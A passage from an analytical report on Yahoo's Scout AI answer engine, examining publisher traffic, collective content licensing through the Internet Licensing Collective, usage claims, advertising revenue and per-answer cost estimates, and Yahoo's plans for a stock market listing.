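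Publishers can already count some of the visits from Scout, because a browser normally identifies the service that sent the reader, but they cannot count impressions, the number of times Scout displays their links. If a gardening site receives 200 visits from Scout in a month, Scout may have displayed its links 2,000 times, with one in ten people clicking, or 200,000 times, with one in a thousand clicking. Without the number of impressions, the site cannot tell whether Scout sends it many or few readers relative to how much it uses the site's work.

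Yahoo could measure how its design affects visits to outside websites by randomly showing some users the blue highlights and others small numbered citations, with the same answers. This would separate the effect of the design from differences in the questions, the users and the quality of the answers. Yahoo may well have run such a test internally, since this is a standard way to develop a search page.

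### Fast Company's objection and Lanzone's reply

In Fast Company Middle East, Mark Wilson doubted that any link design could do enough to support publishing. He argued that Scout's links might improve click-through rates "a hair", but far too little. He compared publishers to McDonald's, which he wrote could not survive if Uber Eats began giving away McDonald's hamburgers.

Pew found that when Google showed a summary, 8 percent of visits led to a click on an ordinary result and 1 percent to a click in the summary, or about 9 percent together. Without a summary, 15 percent of visits led to a click on a result. If better design doubled the clicks inside the summary, the total would rise to about 10 percent. Those clicks would have to increase sevenfold for the total to reach 15 percent. Scout's layout differs from Google's and may far more than double those clicks, but Yahoo would need to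 show this.

The hamburger comparison is a little too strong, because a summary works well for a sports result but is a poor substitute for a restaurant guide that people want to browse. Wilson's main point still holds, since publishers also depend on the short, useful pages that an answer engine replaces most easily.

Lanzone replied that bridging the gap for publishers was Yahoo's "No. 1 job" and that the first design might not be the final one. He didn't claim that the links would be enough. He said that search advertising had worked for publishers, search engines and advertisers, that there should be a way to bring that model to AI search, and that Yahoo was working on versions of it. "I don't know," he added, but he said the result could be much closer to what publishers had before than anything so far, though not exactly the same. The answer was candid but included no offer to publishers.

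Wilson supported his objection with a figure from Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites. Users clicked through to a site once for every 70,900 times that Anthropic's bots took information from it. This ratio doesn't measure clicks from Scout, although Scout uses Anthropic's model.

The ratio of 70,900 page requests to one click does not include Scout's activity. The requests come from Anthropic's own crawlers, some of which collect text for training models, while Scout gets its web material from Bing, whose crawler Microsoft runs. The click is a visit from Anthropic's own service, but readers who follow Scout's links arrive from Yahoo.

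The ratio of crawls to visits is also a poor measure of how often an answer engine sends readers to the pages it uses. Suppose a crawler fetches a page once, and the answer engine uses it in 10,000 answers that bring 50 visits. The ratio of one crawl to 50 visits looks good, but only one answer in 200 produced a visit. If the crawler returned every hour to check for updates, the ratio would look far worse even though readers behaved the same way. To judge Scout, publishers need the number of visits per thousand answers that used their work.

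### The Internet Licensing Collective

On 12 November 2026, two days after Scout left beta, the Internet Licensing Collective (ILC) launched with Scout as its first commercial licensee. The ILC is a nonprofit that licenses many publishers' content to AI companies in a single deal. It was previously called the RSL Collective, after Really Simple Licensing, a standard that lets a website state its licensing terms in a form software can read.

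Music licensing has worked in a similar way for decades. A radio station buys a blanket licence from a collecting society, which divides the money among its members, so the station doesn't have to negotiate with every songwriter. The same method could spare AI search companies from negotiating with every website, since one answer may use five sites and the next may use five others. Boyden, speaking for the collective, said that AI companies "don't need to do 100,000 separate content deals" (WAN-IFRA, 2026).

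More than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms have joined the Internet Licensing Collective, according to a press release quoted in *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026). Membership is free and publishers can keep their existing deals, according to *非営利のAIライセンス組織「ILC」が正式発足、初のパートナーに米ヤフー* (久遠, 2026), published by the Japanese trade site Media Innovation. Publishers also choose which licences to take part in, so some members may not have licensed their work to Yahoo.

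The agreement covers the use of members' content in Scout's answers. It presumably does not let Anthropic train Claude on that content, since Yahoo is the licensee and has no need to train the model. Anthropic separately signed its own first news licence around the same time, according to Rijo. Brian Provost of Yahoo said the ILC gives Scout a way to "access more trusted content". That could mean articles missing from Bing's index, or just permission to use pages that Scout could already reach.

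Yahoo pays a blanket fee that depends on what Leeds calls "demand-side revenue". Guaglione (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of 'Spotify-like' collective AI content licensing model*, reports that Leeds would not disclose the amount and that Yahoo declined an interview. Leeds said the percentage scales with a licensee's revenue. He may have meant that larger companies pay a higher rate, or only that the payment grows with revenue. In either case, a new company with few sales can afford to join, and publishers receive more if it grows.

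Under the ILC agreement, publishers earn more when Scout earns more, even if the reader never clicks a link. This resembles what Lanzone hoped for in January.

### How the ILC divides the money

Leeds compared the ILC to Spotify, which pools its revenue and pays rights holders largely according to their share of listening. He said the comparison is limited because "a song is a song", whereas web content varies widely. A weather forecast, a product review and a war report may each supply one sentence to an answer, but they cost publishers very different amounts to produce.

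The ILC's rules consider how an AI product uses content and whether it credits the publisher. For example, a product that uses an article to check a fact might generate a smaller allocation than one that displays detailed election results and credits the Associated Press, according to Guaglione's report, quoted in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of "Spotify-like" collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026).

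Rules like these amount to a points system. If *F* is the fee, *c* the share that the ILC keeps for its costs and *u* a publisher's points, then publisher *i* receives

$$\text{payment}_i=(1-c)\,F\,\frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

Suppose the fee is $1 million and the ILC keeps 10 percent. The ILC gives 1 point for checking a fact, 3 for displaying content without credit and 5 for displaying it with credit. The fee, points and publishers in this example are invented.

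| Publisher | How Scout used it | Points | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| News agency | Displayed with credit in 100 answers | 500 | $450,000 |
| Local newspaper | Displayed without credit in 100 answers | 300 | $270,000 |
| Reference site | Checked facts for 200 answers | 200 | $180,000 |

Yahoo pays the same $1 million however it assigns credit, so it has no financial reason to hide its sources. But publishers compete for shares of that fixed sum. If Scout had credited the local newspaper, the newspaper would have earned more and the other two less. Wrong citations would also start to cost publishers money, because the payment could go to the wrongly linked site.

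Such a system depends on accurate records of what Scout retrieved, used and displayed. Yahoo holds those records, so the ILC needs a way to check them. Retrieval is fairly easy to log, but it is much harder to establish whether a retrieved passage influenced Claude's wording, particularly if several articles contained the same fact.

The ILC caps its running costs at 10 percent, according to 久遠. That is near the low end of the usual range for such collectives. *AI Licensing 101* (2025), a guide from the publishers' trade group News/Media Alliance, puts their management fees at 5 to 30 percent and says some AI licensing start-ups advertise 25 to 50 percent.

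Leeds said in the launch release that the internet "doesn't need another black-box payment experiment" and promised clear rules for dividing the money. Outsiders cannot yet judge the deal, though the rules may be clear to members. Apart from the size of the fee, neither side appears to have published the percentage, the length of the agreement or which revenue counts. The question of which revenue counts has mattered more since Scout became part of Yahoo Search in November, because an advertisement beside ordinary results on a page that also offers a Scout answer might count in full, in part or not at all.

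Yahoo was a friendly first customer, having supported the RSL standard at its launch in September 2025 along with Reddit, People Inc., Medium and others (RSL, 2025). The agreement shows that the ILC can turn its scheme into a signed contract. It is weaker evidence that Google or OpenAI, which have far more users and made no such commitment, will follow.

The scheme has little force unless more AI companies sign. Digiday wrote that RSL and similar standards have no real enforcement behind them and work only if AI companies respect them. Yahoo's licence is stronger because the ILC can presumably sue a licensee for breach of contract. It can't sue a company that never signed on those grounds, although individual publishers may still sue over copyright.

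### Microsoft's Publisher Content Marketplace

Yahoo had already said in January that it would take part in the pilot of Microsoft's Publisher Content Marketplace, apparently as a buyer of content for Scout. Microsoft says publishers in the marketplace set terms for their content and AI companies pay according to use.

| | Internet Licensing Collective | Publisher Content Marketplace |
|---|---|---|
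| Who runs it | A nonprofit led by publishers | Microsoft |
| Who sets the terms | The collective, for members who opt in | Each publisher |
| How a buyer pays | A blanket fee linked to revenue | According to use |
| Yahoo's role | First commercial licensee | Pilot participant |
| What Yahoo pays | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

A marketplace suits a publisher with exclusive material, like a financial newspaper that breaks its own stories, because it can ask for a high price, though the buyer can refuse. A small recipe site has hundreds of close substitutes and little bargaining power, so it would probably do better in a collective that applies the same rules to everyone. Publishers can use both, because the ILC's licence is non-exclusive. Yahoo would then need to know which agreement applied when Scout used an article available through both.

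The two schemes also give Yahoo different incentives. If Yahoo pays for each use, every additional article in an answer adds cost, so it could save money by having Scout retrieve fewer or cheaper sources. A blanket fee removes that incentive, at least among members' articles, and lets Scout choose the best source for the question.

The marketplace also adds to Yahoo's dependence on Microsoft, which would handle some of Yahoo's payments to publishers as well as its web index. Yahoo said in January that the pilot reflected a shared commitment to "sustainable revenue opportunities for publishers", but it does not seem to have reported what it bought or what publishers earned.

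### Can licensing support every publisher?

In January, Lanzone told Search Engine Land that there was not enough revenue for every publisher to rely on licensing deals with AI companies, and that sending traffic back to the source had worked best. Ten months later, Yahoo signed a licence open to publishers of every size.

The two positions are compatible. A collective can cheaply pay thousands of small publishers, which individual negotiations could not do, but it doesn't create more money to divide. Lanzone was still asking AI companies for stronger links three weeks before the ILC launched. Speaking about losing most of your traffic, he said "you can't run a business that way". Yahoo seems to regard the licence as an addition to referrals. Feng described it as "one way" the company supports publishers.

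The ILC's supporters are more optimistic about the total. Mather Economics, a publishing analysis firm, estimated on the day of the launch that collective licensing could pay publishers 15 to 35 percent of AI companies' revenue. It suggested that the market could be larger than US display advertising within three years. Guaglione reports that Mather started from the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic and used a model based partly on how training data improves AI systems. The estimate is therefore a weak guide to Scout, which needs content for its answers and not for training. It also depends on AI companies accepting the scheme, which most have not done.

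Even at Mather's percentages, a company of Yahoo's size would pay each publisher a modest sum. If Scout's qualifying revenue were a hypothetical $100 million a year, 15 percent would be $15 million. After the ILC took its 10 percent, an equal split among 3,000 members would give each $4,500. At 35 percent, each would get $10,500. Either amount would pay for some freelance articles but not for a reporter. The real split would be very unequal, and some members are platforms with many writers.

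A better test is whether the licence makes up for the visits a publisher loses to Scout. Suppose appearing in a thousand ordinary searches brings a site 50 visits worth 2 cents each, or $1. If appearing in a thousand Scout answers brings only 20 visits, worth 40 cents, the licence would have to pay the missing 60 cents. At that rate, if each of Scout's 3 billion answers had used five members' pages, members would have needed $9 million in total, or a fee of $10 million before the ILC's costs. Members can do this calculation with real numbers once they receive their first payments, but only if Yahoo also gives them the impression and click data it discussed in January.

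## Usage, advertising and the cost of free answers

Scout is free to use, but each new answer costs Yahoo money for the language model and usually for web searches too. Yahoo expects advertising to cover most of this cost. It has published only the total number of answers, which is hard to interpret, and not Scout's revenue or costs.

### What 3 billion answers means

Three billion answers in the 287 days from 27 January to 10 November 2026 is about 10.5 million a day. Yahoo has about 250 million monthly users in the United States. Spread evenly among them, the total is 12 answers each, or a little more than one a month.

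Most of those 250 million people may never have opened Scout. The figure is a 2025 average from the audience measurement firm Comscore, according to the footnotes in Yahoo's launch release. It covers all of Yahoo's services, so it includes people who only check their email. If one in ten used Scout, those 25 million people received an average of 120 answers each, or about three a week. If only one in a hundred did, they averaged more than four a day, which seems too many for a new product.

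The total also doesn't show whether use grew. If use rose steadily from zero, Scout was giving about 21 million answers a day by November, twice the average. If people tried it at launch and then lost interest, the daily number could be far below 10 million.

A larger uncertainty is whether Yahoo counts text that users didn't request, such as a summary at the top of an email or a news article. If each of the 250 million users saw one automatic summary a month, those summaries would total about 2.4 billion, most of the reported figure. Yahoo could also count the same text once per reader, so a headline in Yahoo Finance's stock analysis that a million people read could count as a million answers instead of one.

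Monthly figures for the people who asked Scout a question, and for the questions they asked, would settle most of this.

### Scout beside ChatGPT, Google and Perplexity

| Service | Latest figure here | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Scout | More than 3 billion in 287 days | Answers, which Yahoo has not defined |
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion | Users |
| ChatGPT | About a fifth of Google's volume | Questions that lead to a web search |
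| Google's Gemini app | More than 1 billion a month | Users of the app, not of Google Search |
| Perplexity | 780 million in May 2025 | Queries |

Adam Fry of OpenAI said in November that ChatGPT had grown from 1 billion to 1.2 billion users in two months, Rijo reports. That increase is almost as large as Yahoo's US audience. Fry also said that ChatGPT's search-like queries, meaning any question for which it searches the web, had reached about a fifth of Google's volume. OpenAI has not explained how it made the comparison, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. Southern (2026) notes in *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says* that traffic data gives a different picture.

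Google said in March 2025 that it handled more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 14 billion a day. A fifth of that would put ChatGPT at roughly 2.7 billion a day, about 260 times Scout's daily average. The estimate is crude because Google's number is old and covers the whole world, while Scout's beta was for US users. But even if the estimate were ten times too high, ChatGPT would still be far ahead of Scout.

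Google's AI products are harder to compare with Scout. AI Overviews and AI Mode are closer to what Scout does than the separate chatbot app covered by Rijo (2026) in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. According to Kanchwala, in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI features were driving the strongest annual growth in search queries in five years and that AI Mode queries were about three times as long as traditional ones.

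Perplexity, also an answer engine, is the closest match to Scout. Its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, said it received 780 million queries in May 2025, or about 25 million a day. That is more than twice Scout's average, but Perplexity serves many countries and has probably changed a great deal since then.

### Third in search or third on the web

Yahoo describes itself as both the third-largest search engine in the US and the third-largest US web property. The search ranking depends on how many searches people make there, while the web property ranking depends on how many people visit any of Yahoo's sites. Yahoo says it reaches 90 percent of US internet users each month.

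Yahoo is much smaller by the second measure. StatCounter, which records the visits that search engines send to a large sample of websites, put Yahoo at roughly 3 percent of the US market in 2025. This method misses any search that doesn't lead to a click. If Scout answers questions well enough that people stop clicking, Yahoo's StatCounter share could fall even as people use Yahoo more.

Estimates of Bing's share vary too. PPC Land put it at roughly 3 percent of the US market in January, while Fry's interviewer mentioned 5 percent, apparently without naming a country or a measure. Figures this small and inconsistent are little help in telling whether Scout has raised Yahoo's share by a few tenths of a point.

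Yahoo's third place in search also depends on leaving out chatbots. By OpenAI's definition of a search, ChatGPT handles far more searches than Bing, so including it would probably move Yahoo to fourth. Excluding ChatGPT is reasonable in a ranking of traditional search engines, but it is harder to justify for Scout, which is itself an AI answer engine.

### Where the money comes from

Scout's main source of income is search advertising. Microsoft Advertising supplies the ads and Yahoo controls how they appear. In January, Search Engine Land reported that Yahoo would show ads at the bottom of some Scout responses and charge advertisers for each click. Advertisers owe nothing when people see an ad without clicking, so Yahoo bears the risk that people will ignore it. Some other AI companies had announced that they would charge for each view instead.

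A complete answer gives people less reason to click on sources or ads, particularly ads at the bottom. But someone who has just read a comparison of three hotels in Barcelona may be ready to book one. Microsoft's *How generative AI is reshaping search* reports twice the click-through rate for ads in its Copilot assistant, where they also appear below the response. Microsoft sells those ads, however, and people who ask an assistant about a purchase may already have been closer to buying.

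Yahoo also earns commissions when people buy products through some of Scout's links, which it labels "Yahoo may earn commission from these links". Suppose a user buys $120 running shoes and the shop pays Yahoo 4 percent, or $4.80. If one shopping answer in 500 led to such a purchase, commissions would average about 1 cent per shopping answer. Commissions could also give Yahoo a reason to favour shops that pay them. Users can see from the label that Yahoo may be paid, but not whether payment affected the recommendation.

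A paid version would be a third source of income, but Yahoo has not announced one. Feng told Axios in January, "We want it to be always free". Yahoo could keep the basic service free and still charge for extra features. Lanzone, however, has argued against relying on subscriptions. In MediaPost's *Is Yahoo Ready For Another IPO?* (2026), he compared a subscription-only AI service to Netflix and said that search advertising "was litigated in the late '90s", meaning that advertising had already been shown to work as a way to pay for search.

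In January, Scout's reliance on advertising distinguished it from ChatGPT. EMARKETER's *Yahoo’s Scout turns AI search into an ad-supported answer engine* contrasted Yahoo's free product with OpenAI's subscriptions, at a time when OpenAI was only testing ads. ChatGPT now carries ads, so Yahoo has to compete with it for advertisers as well as users. Although Anthropic supplies the model for Scout, it used the Super Bowl to campaign against ads in chatbots, according to MediaPost.

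### What has changed since the January test

Yahoo began with ads on a small percentage of Scout queries. Near Media ran numerous searches and saw only one ad, for the travel company Expedia, but it expected many more soon because Yahoo already had plenty of search advertisers. Yahoo promised "new, improved opportunities for search advertisers" in its launch release.

Yahoo has since introduced other ad formats, such as sponsored dates in Yahoo Mail. It does not appear to have said that the test is over or published the share of Scout answers that carry an ad.

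The November release changed where Scout's answers appear more clearly than it changed the ads. The answers are now one click away from Yahoo's traditional results, which have carried paid links for more than two decades. Someone who reads an answer about boilers and then switches to the links may click an ad there. Yahoo could credit that income to Scout or to ordinary search, so its figures for Scout's revenue would depend on that choice.

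### What an answer might earn and cost

The average advertising income from an answer is the product of four numbers:

$$r=a\times c\times p\times s$$

Here *a* is the share of answers with ads, *c* the number of ad clicks per answer that has ads, *p* the price of a click and *s* the share of that price that Yahoo keeps. Suppose 30 percent of answers carry ads, 100 such answers produce 5 clicks, each click costs the advertiser $1, and Yahoo keeps 80 percent. Then

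$$r=0.30\times0.05\times\$1\times0.80=\$0.012$$

or 1.2 cents per answer. All four numbers are assumptions.

Yahoo's contract prices are not public, so the figures here are list prices. Anthropic launched Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. Microsoft's 2025 list price for Grounding with Bing Search was $35 per 1,000 searches. Microsoft had just retired its older search APIs, and according to PPC Land, the replacement cost 40 to 483 percent more. These prices may have changed since, and Microsoft lowered the prices of its newer service, Web IQ, in November 2026.

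If Scout gives Haiku 5,000 tokens of instructions and evidence, the input costs 0.5 cents. A 500-token answer costs another 0.25 cents and two web searches cost 7 cents, for a total of 7.75 cents. The average answer earns 1.2 cents from ads, so Yahoo would lose 6.55 cents on it. Across 3 billion such answers, Yahoo would earn $36 million from ads and pay its suppliers about $233 million.

Yahoo is very unlikely to be losing that much, because it probably pays far less than list price. PPC Land also thought Yahoo's arrangement with Microsoft looked negotiated. Microsoft has a reason to offer a discount, since it presumably keeps a share of what advertisers pay for each click in Scout. At list prices, the searches in this example cost more than nine times as much as the model, so Yahoo would save more by negotiating a better deal with Microsoft or running fewer searches than by cutting the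 cost of the model.

| Case, in cents per answer | Ad income | Model | Web searches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List prices and two searches | 1.2 | 0.75 | 7.0 | −6.55 |
| Same, but twice as many ad clicks | 2.4 | 0.75 | 7.0 | −5.35 |
| Same as the first, but searches cost 95 percent less | 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.35 | +0.10 |
| Short email summary with no ad or search | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |

In the first case, doubling the click rate, as Microsoft reports for Copilot, would not cover the costs. To break even without more income, Yahoo would need to pay no more than about $2.25 per 1,000 searches, 94 percent below the 2025 list price. It could also save money by reusing an answer when many people ask the same question within a few minutes, such as why a popular share has fallen.

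The email summary estimate is based on 1,500 tokens of input and 100 of output. If automatic summaries make up much of the 3 billion, the total cost would be a fraction of $233 million, but the 3 billion would also be a less impressive usage figure.

Averages also hide large differences between questions. If an ad beside an answer about car insurance cost $10 a click and had the same click rate, the answer would earn 40 cents, enough to cover its own cost and that of four answers without ads. A question about why the sky is blue will probably never earn anything, but someone who gets a good answer may come back to ask about insurance.

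The calculation leaves out staff and Yahoo's own computers. It also leaves out payments to publishers, part of which rise with revenue.

### The ads that an answer replaces

When a Scout answer replaces an ordinary results page, Yahoo loses the chance to show ads on that page. For example, if the page would have earned 3 cents and the Scout answer earns 1.2 cents, Yahoo is 1.8 cents worse off before it pays for the model or the searches. Yahoo told Search Engine Land that it expected fewer ads in Scout than in Yahoo Search, so Scout answers could often earn less than the pages they replace.

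Google's results offer some evidence that the problem is real. Its search revenue growth slowed for a second straight quarter in the third quarter of 2026, and Google said this was partly because AI Mode makes less money, according to Southern (2026) in *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth*. Forrester (2026) also concluded, in *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow*, that AI Mode was growing faster than its revenue.

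Google's advertising business is still growing, though. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that clicks on Google's ads rose 8 percent in the quarter and the price of each click rose 4 percent. Google can afford to wait for AI Mode to earn more, and unlike Yahoo, it doesn't rent its model and index.

Yahoo benefits if Scout answers questions that people would otherwise have taken to ChatGPT, because those questions earned Yahoo nothing before.

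### Does Scout have to beat its rivals?

Near Media thought Scout was unlikely to take market share from Gemini or ChatGPT but would probably lead Yahoo's existing users to search more often. It wrote that Yahoo would consider Scout a success if this brought in more search revenue. Lanzone had told Near Media that he saw Scout more as a way to improve Yahoo's own services than as an entry into the general AI search market. According to Liedtke, Lanzone also hopes Scout will act as a "flywheel" that sends people to Yahoo's other sites.

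This is a modest goal, and Yahoo doesn't need to persuade people who already read their email on Yahoo to install a new app. Suppose Scout leads one in ten of its US users to make one extra ordinary search a week, and each search earns 2 cents after costs. That comes to 1.3 billion searches and $26 million a year. Visits to Yahoo Finance or Yahoo Sports, which carry their own ads, could add to this. But $26 million is small for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, so Scout would need to change habits more than this to affect Yahoo's results much.

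The opposing case is that Yahoo's users also use its rivals' services. Someone reading Yahoo Mail can open ChatGPT in another tab, and will make a habit of it if ChatGPT is even a little better. Jeremy Ring, one of Yahoo's first employees, asked in Liedtke's article what would enable Yahoo to compete with "all the bigger companies using AI", and doubted that the best engineers would suddenly want to work there. PPC Land wrote that private equity ownership limits how much Yahoo can spend compared with AI companies that raise billions.

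Ask.com, the search engine Lanzone used to run, closed on 1 May 2026. IAC's *A Farewell to Ask.com* (2026) says the company closed it to "sharpen its focus" but gives no figures. Three months earlier, EMARKETER had described Ask.com as an AI-driven answer engine that produced magazine-style articles, so adding AI was evidently not enough to keep it open. The comparison with Yahoo is weak because Ask.com had no popular email or finance service to bring people back every day.

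The modest goal of getting Yahoo's users to search more than they did before is a more convincing account of what Yahoo needs than beating ChatGPT. Yahoo could show an increase by reporting how total searches, and the revenue from them, differ between people who have Scout and a similar group who do not. A rise in Scout answers alone would not be enough, because some of them replace ordinary searches.

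### Costs, profits and a stock market listing

At the Axios conference in June, Lanzone avoided a question about the cost of AI and noted that Yahoo has the benefit of being private. Private companies in the US generally don't have to publish their accounts, and disclosing the cost would weaken Yahoo's position in negotiations with suppliers. His avoidance of the question is therefore poor evidence that the cost is alarming.

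His statements that Yahoo is "very profitable" are equally poor evidence that Scout is. They cover the whole company, and he used the same words in a 2023 interview, long before Scout existed, as Fox Business' *Yahoo CEO says company is going public again* reported. Profits from mail, finance and ordinary search could easily hide a loss on AI answers.

In the same 2023 interview, Lanzone said Yahoo was ready to return to the stock market. MediaPost reported that he called the company "ready financially" in December 2025, but that it had not filed for a listing by February 2026. MediaPost also cited estimates that Yahoo could be worth $20 billion or more, four times what Apollo paid in 2021. Apollo owns 90 percent of Yahoo and Verizon owns the rest, so both have a strong interest in Yahoo giving investors a convincing story about AI.

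Lanzone told the June conference, "The plan is not to stay private forever." He said Yahoo still had things to accomplish internally before going public, but added, "I don't think it's too far off." There has been no sign of a public filing since, though US companies can begin the process confidentially.

A listing would require Yahoo to publish audited accounts and describe its main risks, which would probably include its reliance on Microsoft and Anthropic. Yahoo might still not report Scout separately, particularly now that Scout is part of Yahoo Search. Investors could then see whether Yahoo's search business as a whole was growing and how its costs had changed, but not how much each Scout answer costs.
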